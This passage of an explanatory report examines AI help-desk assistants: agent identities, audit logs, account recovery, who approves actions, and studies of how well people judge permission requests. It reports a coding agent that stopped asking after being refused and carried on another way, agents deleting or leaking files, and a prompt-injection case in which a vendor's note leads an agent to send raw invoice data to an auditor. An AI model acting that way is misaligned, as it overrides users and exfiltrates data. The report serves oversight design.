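and the employee's own roles have dropped out. The software checks hers only when she starts the workflow, and an administrator can open that entrance to any signed-in user. An auditor who looked at the agent alone would see "dynamic user" and a short approved list, and could easily conclude that it had no more rights than she did.

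Another rule may push companies towards giving AI accounts broad access. A run fails unless the invoker satisfies the access list of every component further down the chain, including components that the run doesn't need. To avoid tracing such failures, an administrator could be tempted to use one account that passes every check.

Azure SRE Agent can use a user's permissions instead, by requesting temporary access when its own are insufficient. Microsoft separates approval from permission, with one setting for whether the agent must ask before acting and another for whether it can access the system. Only people with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve the agent's proposed actions. This prevents other people who chat with the agent from approving a restart, but an administrator of the agent doesn't necessarily have authority over the application being restarted. The company has to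 make sure the same people have both kinds of authority, or require separate approval from the application's owner.

### What the log records

ServiceNow stores each run of an agent as an execution plan, with its objective, tasks, messages and tool calls, so an employee's approval should be among the messages. The history of the changed record may not identify a person, judging by questions that customers posted on ServiceNow's forum. In *Now Assist AI Agent updates to Incident shows AI did it* (2026), a customer found that ticket updates appeared under the name "AI", while the older chat feature had shown a person's name. In *Why Are AI‑Generated Work Notes Showing Null as the User?* (2026), the workflow used a dynamic user, and the author of its notes appeared as "null". In *How to find AI agent updated history*, divyanshupa described an HR workflow that changed an employee's medical policy,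 and the history showed an identifier that nobody could trace and that changed with every run.

Three complaints don't show how common the problem is, and a faulty set-up may explain some of them. But they suggest that a buyer should make one test change under each identity and read the log entries. An entry of "AI" is accurate if the assistant made the change, but it leaves out who asked and who approved. An entry with only the employee's name would be worse, because it would look as if she had made the change by hand.

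A useful entry for action (e) names the requester, the approver and the account that made the change. In *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization*, Datadog, which sells monitoring software, describes a log that comes close to this. It attributes an action to the agent and, where applicable, to the user who authorised it, though not yet for every agent and action. There is no settled standard. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft for the body that sets internet standards, that existing logs often record isolated events without consistently connecting them to what the user wanted and who delegated the task.

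Access can also outlast the record of how someone got it. ServiceNow makes its records of tool calls unavailable after 13 months. If an owner asks in month 14 why an employee is in a privileged group, the call that added her will no longer be in those records. The company should store the approval with the group membership so that it lasts as long as the access does.

### Why account recovery is a special case

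For most actions, the employee's sign-in establishes who is giving permission. But an employee who needs her second login factor reset has lost part of what she signs in with, so the usual proof of identity is weakest when the action would give whoever is asking access to the account. Help desks are a known target for impersonation. The NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, advises companies in *Incidents impacting retailers* to review how their help desks authenticate staff before resetting passwords. The attack on Meta's consumer support assistant shows that one weak check can expose many accounts when software applies it. Meta confirmed that email verification had failed during password resets. Muncaster (2026), in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*, reported over 20,000 affected accounts, and two days later Europa Press reported 34,000 in *La brecha de seguridad en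 la IA de soporte de Meta* (2026).

An employee who loses her phone can avoid account recovery if she has also registered a security key, because she can sign in with the key and add a new phone herself. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) tell organisations to encourage at least two separate means of signing in for this reason. Giving every new employee a spare key may well do more for security than any improvement to the assistant.

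When she has no other way in, the guidelines recognise four general methods.

| Method | How it works | How it may fail an honest employee |
|---|---|---|
| Saved recovery code | She received a random code when she enrolled and keeps it offline. It works once | The code is in a drawer at the office |
| Issued recovery code | The system sends a code to an address it verified earlier. The code lasts at most 10 minutes by text or voice, or 24 hours by email | The text goes to the phone she lost, or the email to the mailbox she can't open |
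| Recovery contact | Someone she named in advance receives the code and passes it to her | The contact is on holiday |
| Repeated identity proofing | She proves who she is again, with steps like those at enrolment | It takes longer, and her documents may not match the company's records |

All four rely on something that existed before the conversation began, so a persuasive story in the chat doesn't help an impostor. The guidelines also allow other methods, such as dealing with one of the organisation's agents, but only after a documented risk analysis. "Agents" here presumably means human agents. Using an AI assistant to judge from the conversation whether someone sounds genuine seems to need at least as much justification.

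To keep the check independent, the company has to limit what the assistant can do with it. The recovery address should come from the account record, not the chat. The identity system should compare the code and return only whether it matched, and the assistant shouldn't be able to record a pass. NIST also requires a notification to the addresses stored with the account after every recovery, with instructions for someone who didn't request the recovery. This gives the real employee a chance to report a fraudulent reset quickly, though it won't prevent one.

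Microsoft sells a version of repeated proofing in which an outside provider verifies the employee's identity and Microsoft adds a face check. The system matches details such as first and last name to the employee's account, so Microsoft tells customers to clean up their HR data first. An employee who appears as "Liz" in the HR system and "Elizabeth" in her passport might fail. Microsoft calls recovery through the help desk a bottleneck and a lasting security risk. The company has a product to sell, but NIST's list is based on the same reasoning.

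Action (d) also becomes safer if the company splits it into two steps. Under NIST's guidelines, an organisation should generally assume that someone else has a lost phone, and one factor is enough to report the loss. The assistant could therefore suspend the old phone as soon as she signs in with her password and reports it missing, but register a new one only after she passes a recovery check. Between the two steps, the account must still require a second factor, or suspending the phone would make the account less secure. An impostor with her password could lock her out by reporting the phone missing, but NIST considers that risk usually smaller than the risk of leaving a compromised factor active.

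An analyst's approval adds little if it is based only on the chat the assistant already has. The analyst can usefully confirm that the identity check ran and that the security team hasn't blocked the account for a reason that wasn't visible to the assistant.

### Choosing the approver

The people who could give permission differ in what they know and what they stand to gain. The delays below are rough guesses for a company with staffed office hours.

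| | Requester | Analyst | System owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What she has open, and whether this is a good time | Whether the fix suits the fault | Who should have access, and who else depends on the system |
| Authority | Interruptions to her own work, and uses of her own data | Technical fixes, and whatever owners have delegated | Access to the system and changes to it |
| Delay | Seconds, while she is in the chat | Minutes | Hours, sometimes days |
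| Incentive | To agree to anything that might end the problem | To clear the queue | To refuse or put it off, because misuse would be the owner's problem and the delay is someone else's |

The strictest approver isn't always the safest. An owner who takes three days over each request encourages employees to borrow a colleague's login, which is worse than most of the access they asked for. Deputies can help, and Tarleton State University's security policy *AC-5* lets owners name someone to act for them. It also requires owners or their deputies to keep a list of everyone with special access and review it regularly, which can catch access that was appropriate when granted but no longer is.

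The requester's manager is a fourth candidate, and in IBM's example the manager approves the reporting tool. Managers usually know whether an employee's job requires the access, which the owner of a large system can't know for everyone. But managers also want their team to keep working, which gives them a reason to approve. For an ordinary application, the owner could decide once that the manager's approval is enough. Adding someone to a privileged group should probably require approval from both the manager and the owner.

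Software may not check any of this. In a supervised ServiceNow workflow, the approver is a named "support user". ServiceNow tells administrators to choose someone who meets the agent's security criteria and, if the agent runs as a dynamic user, has the roles needed to run it. An analyst can meet both conditions without having any authority over who joins the group.

### Permission given once for everyone

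For much IT work, an administrator should write a standing rule that covers every employee. The company owns the laptops, so she can authorise the assistant to reinstall the VPN client on any of them, and approving each reinstall separately would add nothing. But she can't consent on the employees' behalf, so the assistant still has to ask each of them before rebooting their laptop.

Separation of duties applies to the set-up as well. If one administrator creates the assistant's account, chooses its roles, builds the agent and lets its tools run without approval, she has in effect approved all its future actions alone. ServiceNow's *Identity release notes* describe a separate administrative role for creating AI accounts and managing their roles, so a company can give that job to someone other than the agent's builder. Shared agents need similar care because, according to ServiceNow's *Role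 masking for AI agents*, different business units can each add roles to an agent's approved list without changing one another's entries. Most employees will notice no difference, since the agent still can't exceed their own roles. But for someone with rights in several units, each added role can let the agent do more, and nobody may have approved the combination.

### Can an employee refuse a fix?

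If a user requested a VPN fix herself and then refuses to allow it, her refusal harms hardly anyone else. Her VPN stays broken, and the assistant can offer another remedy or hand the case to an analyst.

When the company wants the change, however, for example because the old VPN client has a security hole, a reasonable compromise is to let her choose when the fix happens but not whether it does. Her refusal would leave her colleagues exposed, and the laptop isn't hers. She might postpone the reboot until five o'clock, when it would go ahead after a warning and time to save her work. If the laptop is already spreading malware, the company can't wait even that long. Employment law or a workplace agreement may give her further rights, particularly over personal data on the device.

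The wording of the question should match the choice the user has. If the buttons read "Allow" and "Deny" but the laptop reboots either way, she learns that her answer doesn't count, and she may assume the same next time, when it does. Buttons that read "Now" and "At 5 pm" would be honest. She also needs a way to reach a person, because some refusals are right. For example, a laptop that is controlling a two-day laboratory run should get an exemption if the run is only half finished, and the assistant may not be able to tell that the run is happening.

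Fixes that start automatically can run without asking the user's permission. ServiceNow notes that an agent with an automated trigger runs in a system session, with no user in a conversation. If such an agent reboots a laptop, the person using it will get no warning unless someone has built a step that looks up who she is and sends her a message.

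## Do people judge permission requests well?

The right person can still give the wrong answer to a permission request. An employee may agree to a reboot without noticing that the assistant also plans to delete her local mail archive. An owner may approve a change to an access group because the group's name looks familiar. Experiments from 2026 found that people approve many requests they should refuse, and that the information in the request makes a large difference. The participants supervised agents that handled email, documents, purchases or code rather than IT support, so the figures are only a guide for help desks.

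### Four ways to show one request

Some harmful permission requests look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the totals. Hostile text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

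The same thing could happen on a help desk. Suppose the assistant, trying to clear an error, makes the group "VPN users" a member of a privileged group. It then asks the owner of "VPN users" to add one employee. The request looks routine to the owner, but approving it gives the employee privileged access.

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions. There were four displays, with 20 people assigned to each:

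- The short description was a conventional prompt with a brief account of the action.
- The exact details added the precise tool call, such as the file and the recipient.
- The full log added the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in time order.
- The ledger contained the same facts as the log but arranged them. It quoted the user's instructions, listed the exact action, and stated the combined effect in one or two sentences, with links to the events behind them. It didn't say whether the action broke the instructions.

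| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts in any form. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points when people saw the full log instead of the short description, and by another 8.3 points when they saw the ledger instead of the log. The second drop is uncertain. After adjusting for task type and length, Hossain and colleagues estimated it at 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The ledger also saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log, and people found it no harder to use, which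 is a fair reason to prefer it even if it doesn't prevent more unsafe approvals.

Even with the ledger, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, as it would with the nested access groups, they approved 7 of 30 requests with the ledger, the same number as with the log.

The participants also had an advantage that real approvers may lack, because the statements of effect they read were correct. In practice, software has to work out the effect first. The researchers tested their own software on 120 violations, and it recognised 89% of them. When some records of the agent's actions were missing, it recognised only 64% of the violations that built up over several steps. A request can't include an effect that the software missed, and a confident but incomplete statement might make people less suspicious than no statement.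 *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways to display an agent's work and found a similar problem. A redesigned display made users more confident, especially when they were wrong. One suspected reason is that it put green check marks beside requirements the agent hadn't met.

### What the rates mean for 1,000 actions

Suppose an assistant proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them unsafe, and people judge them as the volunteers did. With the short description, they catch 9 of the 20 unsafe actions (45%) and refuse 82 of the 980 good ones (8.3%). At 16.3 seconds each, the 1,000 decisions take about four and a half hours.

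| Display | Unsafe actions caught, of 20 | Good actions refused, of 980 | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 9 | 82 | 4.5 |
| Exact details | 11 | 98 | 6.5 |
| Full log | 13 or 14 | 123 | 10.7 |
| Ledger | 15 | 139 | 9.2 |

The hour totals use the median time per decision as if it were the average. The true totals are probably higher, because a few decisions usually take much longer than the rest.

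Replacing the short description with the ledger catches about six more unsafe actions, but people also refuse 57 more good ones and spend 4.7 more hours reading. That is about nine wrong refusals and 46 minutes of reading for each extra unsafe action caught. If a wrong refusal takes ten minutes to sort out, each extra catch takes roughly two hours and 20 minutes in total. That time is well spent if it stops a stranger from being added to a privileged group, but wasted if it only prevents a network service from being restarted at a bad moment.

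These figures show that the earlier rule for when a permission gate is worthwhile needs correcting. The example used there assumed that the person reviewing requests catches 80% of wrong actions and never refuses a right one. The volunteers caught between 45% and 76% of wrong actions and refused between 8% and 14% of good requests.

Scoring reviewers by how often they are right would also be a mistake, because it would reward people who approve actions without reading them. Someone who approves all 1,000 actions this way is right 980 times, while someone who studies the ledger as the volunteers did is right about 856 times.

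### When unsafe requests are rare

Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers soon had reason to check each one closely. In the 1,000-action example, only one request in 50 is unsafe, and the share is probably even lower on many help desks.

People are worse at spotting things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that established this. People searched pictures for a target, and when the share of pictures containing one fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect.

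Permission requests differ from pictures, and the effect may depend on what people learn about their mistakes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that people demand more evidence before they report a rare target. In several of the experiments it reviews, this happened only when people learned after each answer whether it was right. On a help desk, people who approve a good action see the problem go away within a minute, but they may not find out for weeks that an approval was unsafe. They therefore seem more likely to learn to approve requests than to learn caution.

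More direct evidence comes from programming. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask for permission before it runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 13.6%, people would catch fewer than three of the 20 unsafe actions in the example, and at 5%, one.

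This result may be too pessimistic. Anthropic published it to explain why an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would replace permission requests as the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. The article doesn't say whether the dangerous command came at a random point, and testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. A system owner who gets three requests a week about her own access group should do much better. But in this test, as in real work and unlike in the experiment with the four displays, each person met a single unsafe request among many routine ones.

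The same figures show that a person may add little to a good automatic check. The automatic reviewer allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense only if people check more carefully when the stakes are high, which the testers had little reason to do.

One possible remedy is to make unsafe requests less rare by adding fake ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays with a known T into the 250 real ones, and pointed out the T after each answer, the students found more of the Ts in the real displays. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the extra displays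 mainly improved detection of the kind that appeared often in them. Airport security already does something similar by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage.

A help desk could occasionally send its analysts and system owners a fake permission request, such as one to add a contractor to the payroll group. The system would never carry out these requests, even if someone approved them. The requests would have to resemble the mistakes the assistant makes, and the help desk should tell approvers about the test as soon as they answer. Nobody seems to have tried this with permission requests. Even if the tests didn't make approvers more attentive, they would measure the share of bad requests that people catch, which a company otherwise has to guess.

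### Why people stop reading

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing many. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, up from the 93% reported earlier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer in the 1,000-action example would approve 98%. It is more telling that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but a plan arrives once and explains what the agent is trying to do, while requests for single commands arrive all day.

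*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests all looked alike. Another, who had three hours to deliver some work, didn't read anything. These accounts are self-reported and probably overstate how careful people are.

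About 77% of the practitioners look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. This gives some hope for the requests that matter most on a help desk. It also means that practitioners are least likely to scrutinize a dangerous action when it looks routine, like the request to send report.csv.

Requests can also fail because they tell people too little. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of AI agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. In 105, the user's review was part of the problem. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without review, often to escape hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do, and a few involved both problems. For example, a request to run a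 setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

These reports show how bad the harm from agents can be, but not how often it happens, because people rarely write about the sessions that went well. Among reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss and another 29% involved damage that took substantial effort to repair. One user switched off an agent's delete protection so that it could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

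The problems of frequent requests and poor information make each other worse. People who can't understand requests learn that reading them is pointless, and when requests come every few minutes, they have no time to investigate the unclear ones. A company therefore has to send fewer requests and make them more informative.

Reviewers can catch more unsafe actions when they are asked less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, and in its simulation, additional requests help up to a point and then do harm. The paper assumes the shape of the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, but Anthropic's two catch rates allow a rough illustration. Suppose an assistant proposes 200 actions a day, of which four are unsafe, and three of the unsafe ones are among the 20 actions that change someone's access. Suppose also that a reviewer catches 17% of unsafe actions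 in the first 50 requests of the day and 5% after that.

If the assistant asks about all 200 actions, the reviewer catches an average of 8% of the unsafe ones, or about 32 in 100 days. If it asks only about the 20 access changes, the reviewer catches about 51, which is over 50% more from a tenth of the requests. Most of the unsafe actions would still get through either way, which is a good reason for written rules to forbid whatever they can before anyone is asked.

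Another way to reduce requests is to let people review results instead of commands. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. A help desk could do the same for configuration files, because an analyst can compare the old and new versions. But it can't hold back a reboot, and it has to approve resetting a second login factor before anyone learns whether the person in the chat was an impostor.

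### The rules people write for themselves

Standing rules are supposed to spare people repeated questions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested whether they also protect people better. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise the simulated day described earlier, in which seven of the 18 actions overreached. One group of 34 approved or refused every action. A second group of 44 decided only on the ten actions the AI reviewer sent them. The last group of 35 first wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

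| | Every action approved by hand | AI reviewer | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who judged every action (95% interval: 8 to 32 points). The 14.5-point gap with the AI reviewer could be due to chance after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. The standing rules spared people seven requests each, but the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance in so short a session. Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later than everyone else, which might have skewed the comparison, but the result was similar without them.

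The rules protected people poorly mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left them to judge each request themselves. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when the assistant asked, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15.

Choosing "ask" was reasonable at the time. For private information, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", and they couldn't have known when they set the rule that the task would never require any. But "ask" protects people only if they judge better when the request arrives, and many did not. In 56 cases, a participant had to decide on an action after saying, before the simulated day, that the assistant should never take it. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

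The approval rates in the table aren't quite comparable, because people who had banned a category never saw requests about it. But even if every action that skipped the request counts as a refusal, people with standing rules approved 54% of the overreach, against 40% in the group that judged everything. It isn't clear why. Perhaps people who have set rules assume that whatever still reaches them has passed some kind of check, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

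A fair objection to the measure is that an action can go beyond the request and still be welcome. Nearly everyone in all three groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and they may have been glad it did. That is harder to say of reading private messages, which 74% of those with standing rules approved when asked, compared with 35% of those who judged every action. On a help desk, an employee who asked about her VPN might well welcome an overdue update, but she doesn't have the authority to approve extra access.

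Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control. A company would therefore learn little about whether employees stop its assistant's wrong actions by asking them if they feel in charge of it.

Administrators write most of a help desk's standing rules, and they too are tempted to choose "ask" whenever they are unsure. They can test whether a question is useful by naming the fact that would make the answer no. For a reboot, that fact is that the employee is in the middle of something, which only she knows. If nobody can name such a fact, the answer will probably always be yes, and the administrator should write the decision into the rule instead. Often this means making the rule narrower. For example, "ask before installing software" could become "allow anything in the company's catalogue and forbid the rest".

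### Predicting the answer

Software could learn to answer permission requests for people if their answers are consistent. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 200 people on which personal data an imaginary assistant could share in situations such as booking a flight or filing taxes. They then tried to predict each person's answers by giving a language model that person's earlier decisions, along with suggestions based on people who had answered similarly.

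The system predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly. Always predicting yes would have been right 69% of the time. The system scored 66.9%, slightly worse than that, when it had none of a person's earlier decisions, and 77.7% when it had decisions from one to four earlier situations. It was right 94.4% of the time on the quarter of requests where it was most confident.

The system shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had said never to. The test also left out all "ask me next time" answers, which presumably came from the cases where people were least sure. The system is safer when it doesn't predict the cases it is less confident about, but the user then has to answer three-quarters of the questions.

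The company would learn only what someone would click, even from a perfect predictor. When participants wrongly believed that the imaginary assistant needed the data it asked for, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system trained on those answers would learn the same mistake. On a help desk, the training data would be mostly hurried approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that permission systems shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

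*Hedwig* (2026) describes a more careful use of the same idea, in a coding agent that learns from a developer's past decisions when to check in. The agent keeps firm limits separate from what it has learned and explains each check-in. A help-desk assistant could reasonably learn that one employee always wants reboots after five o'clock, but it shouldn't learn that the owner of an access group always approves requests, because authorisation is supposed to be a fresh decision about a particular person.

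### What a help-desk request should show

Someone who receives a permission request has to work out what the assistant will do, what effects that will have, whether they could be corrected, and whether the action fits what the employee wanted. The request should include all of this information so that the recipient doesn't have to open anything else.

| Part | Wording | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | "VPN stopped working this morning, I have a client call at 3" | Tested only together with a full log. Unsafe approvals fell from 43.3% to 32.5% |
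| Exact action | Remove the old VPN client, install the new one, restart this laptop | Tested. Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% to 43.3% |
| Effect | You will be offline for about four minutes, and all your programs will close | Tested as part of the ledger, against a log with the same facts. The gain was uncertain |
| Can it be undone? | We can put the old client back, but you will lose any unsaved work | Reasoned only |

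The employee's original request should appear in the permission request because it helps the approver see when the assistant is asking for too much access. If the owner of a privileged group reads "VPN stopped working" just above "She will be able to open everyone's payroll records", the mismatch is hard to miss. An employee's complaint is less helpful than the instructions in the experiment, though, because those said what the agent must not do, and employees rarely state such limits.

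The exact action shown in a permission request should come from the command the system is about to run. Hossain and colleagues built their ledger from a separate record of the agent's actions, never from the agent's description of them. Like a hand-off summary, such a description can repeat the assistant's misunderstanding, and an assistant that has read hostile text may word it to get the user's approval.

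A permission request should describe the action's effect in ordinary words. A group name such as "FIN-APP-RW" means nothing to most managers, so the request should say that members of the group can change payments. This is easier for help-desk assistants than for general-purpose agents, because most help-desk actions come from a short list. An administrator can describe each action's effect in advance and have the system fill in the name of the laptop or employee.

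None of these experiments tested adding a line to the permission request that says whether the action can be undone. The reasons to include one are that the practitioners said recoverability affects their decisions, and that much of the loss in the reports of damaged files was permanent. However, people who read "this can be undone" may approve more casually, and reversing a setting doesn't always reverse the harm, as with access to a privileged group.

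The answers that a permission request offers also matter. After one programmer refused several requests from a coding agent, it stopped asking and carried on another way. He couldn't tell whether it still complied with his refusals. An employee who refuses a reboot may mean that this is a bad time, that she wants a different fix, or that she wants the assistant to leave her laptop alone. Three separate buttons would let her say which. This suggestion is also based on reasoning and has not been tested.

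The ledger gives more information than the short description, but people took twice as long per decision with it and found it much more demanding. For a reboot, the four lines in the table are probably enough. The assistant's earlier actions matter more to an analyst or system owner deciding about access, because there the earlier steps can change the meaning of the last one.

A company could settle some of these questions by sending two versions of fake unsafe requests and comparing how often people approve each. If the real difference is as large as the one between the short description and the ledger, about 40 fake requests per version should usually be enough to detect it. Detecting a difference as small as the one between the log and the ledger would take more than 450 per version, which is more than most help desks could send without annoying the people who answer them.

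## How reliable are these assistants in IT departments, and do users trust them?

Few companies have published measurements of assistants that change real employees' computers and accounts. Laboratory studies show that people approve many requests they should refuse, but they don't measure how often a help-desk assistant proposes something wrong or whether its fixes work. The most detailed evidence from a live IT department comes from Amazon's trial of VIGIL, and most of the rest comes from companies that sell such assistants.

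### Amazon's VIGIL pilot

Amazon ran VIGIL for ten weeks on 100 Windows computers of one HP type. Amazon chose this type because these computers have limited computing resources, often have trouble with the company's own software, and account for a large share of IT support contacts. Participants were told to try VIGIL before contacting human support. They opened 153 sessions, about one and a half per computer.

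VIGIL's policy engine sorts every command that would change the computer into one of three classes. An "allow" command runs immediately, a "warn" command waits for the user's consent, and a "deny" command never runs, even if the user wants it to. Users therefore can't approve the riskiest actions by mistake.

Ahuja and colleagues judged VIGIL's work by comparing it with what human support engineers had done in similar cases. They searched more than 60,000 old support cases and used a language model to confirm the matches. They found matches for 60 of the 153 new sessions (39%), so the comparison covers only those.

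| Measure | VIGIL | Human support |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to a diagnosis (median) | 11 internal cycles | 18 conversational turns |
| Time to a diagnosis (median) | 36.5 seconds | At least 2.7 minutes, by assumption |
| Quality of the response, as scored by AI | 8.0 out of 10 | Not scored |
| Cases that could end without an analyst | 82%, by estimate | Not applicable |

The pilot's headline result, 39% fewer rounds of interaction, compares 11 VIGIL cycles with 18 human turns. A VIGIL cycle is a round of reasoning, tool use or checking inside the software, while a human turn is a message that one person writes and another waits for. During diagnosis, the user wrote VIGIL only her first message, so her own effort probably fell by much more than 39%.

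Amazon knew that a typical contact with human support lasted 26.5 minutes, but not how much of that time the engineer spent on diagnosis. To compare speeds, Ahuja and colleagues assumed a tenth, which makes VIGIL at least four times as fast. That assumption favors the engineers, so VIGIL very likely did reach a diagnosis sooner, but it may not have been the right one. Accuracy about the root cause scored 7.1 out of 10, the lowest of the five qualities in the automated scoring.

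The 82% is an estimate of the share of matched cases that could have ended without an analyst, not the share that did. The estimate had only medium confidence for over half of the cases counted in the 82%, and the high-confidence cases make up 39% of matched cases. Matched cases resemble problems that engineers had already solved, so they may have been easier than the rest. If none of the other 93 sessions could have ended without an analyst, the share for the whole pilot would be about 32%. Amazon could have resolved much of this uncertainty by asking each user the next day whether the problem was gone.

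VIGIL's tools ran without an error in 95.3% of 1,586 calls, which shows that the connections to the computers worked but doesn't show whether the repairs did.

### Who answered the trust survey

At the end of the pilot, 23 of the 100 participants completed a questionnaire. They gave VIGIL 4.29 out of 5 for trust and 86.2 out of 100 for usability, compared with an average of 68 for software. They also reported a low workload, 2.53 out of 7.

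The people who answered gave very good scores, but the other 77 may have been busy, indifferent or annoyed. If those 77 had averaged 3 out of 5 for trust, the average for the whole pilot would have been 3.3. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose to respond may differ from the rest.

Unexpectedly, the 16 respondents whose sessions had no matching old case rated VIGIL higher than the full group did, with an average of 4.44 for trust. Ahuja and colleagues think this shows that examining the computer itself is useful even when the company has no record of a similar problem. They may be right, but the other seven respondents must have averaged about 3.9, and two people who were unhappy for any reason could account for the whole gap.

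Eight people added comments. Users valued being able to see what VIGIL was doing and why, and several wanted it to have more permissions so it could finish tasks by itself. They apparently weren't convinced that every consent question was necessary.

Everyone in the pilot had the consent step, so the results can't show whether it made people trust VIGIL more, prevented any harm or just slowed things down. The reported measures also don't include how many consent requests users saw or how many they refused. The pilot was also too small to rule out rare accidents. Even if none of the 153 sessions had done any damage, the true rate could be as high as about 2%, and a company with 50,000 sessions a year would then have up to about 1,000 damaging ones.

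### Fixify's data from 40 companies

Fixify sells a help-desk service in which AI agents plan and propose actions, and human analysts approve or reject them. In August 2026, the company published a report on how early adopters use agentic AI in IT (Fixify, 2026). Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten erledigen bei Early Adopters jeden dritten IT-Arbeitsschritt* (2026), an article in a Swiss IT magazine, describes the report's data, which cover 17,929 plans with 147,351 planned actions. The agents produced these plans at more than 40 companies between mid-March and mid-June 2026.

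The agents carried out about a third of the actions. Their share was 37.9% for software and applications, 28.7% for identity and access, and 22.9% for employee onboarding and offboarding. Fixify attributes the differences to people staying more involved where a change is hard to undo. That would be sensible, but Netzwoche points out that the data don't prove it. The agents' share was also low for hardware requests, at 26.6%, perhaps because someone has to handle the equipment in person.

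*AI agents now handle one-third of IT actions*, an article by the technology consultancy Okoone, reports that only 39.4% of the agents' actions ran an automated operation, such as unlocking an account, and only 1.1% ran a complete workflow. The rest were messages to the requester (27.7%), first comments on a ticket (13.2%), instructions to analysts (9.8%) and waiting (8.8%). The one-third figure therefore does not show how many of the repairs the agents made. An assistant could raise its share of the actions by writing more messages, without fixing anything more.

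Published accounts also disagree about a figure that rose from 23% in March to 41% in June. Netzwoche and Techstrong.it describe it as the share of actions that AI carried out, while Okoone describes it as the share of proposals that analysts approved. The first reading fits the other numbers better. AI carried out about a third of actions overall, which is between 23% and 41%, as expected if those are monthly shares. Under the second reading, if analysts approved 41% of proposals in June and rejected 16%, they would have left 43% undecided.

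Even on the first reading, much of the rise may come from a change in how the agents planned. Conditional steps, which an agent takes only if some condition holds, fell from 48% to 25% of the steps in its plans. If Fixify calculates the AI's share as a percentage of all planned steps, leaving out steps that would never have run raises that share without the AI doing any more work. In the extreme case where no conditional step ever ran, the AI's share of the remaining steps rose only from 44% to 55%.

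### How often the automated operations failed

Of 52,689 automated operations, 9.6% failed. The failure rate was 13.5% for identity and access operations and 18.5% for those involving new and departing employees. Plans contained about three operations on average. If failures were independent, roughly a quarter of three-operation plans would have had at least one failure, rising to nearly half for new and departing employees. Failures probably cluster in the same difficult cases, so the true shares should be lower.

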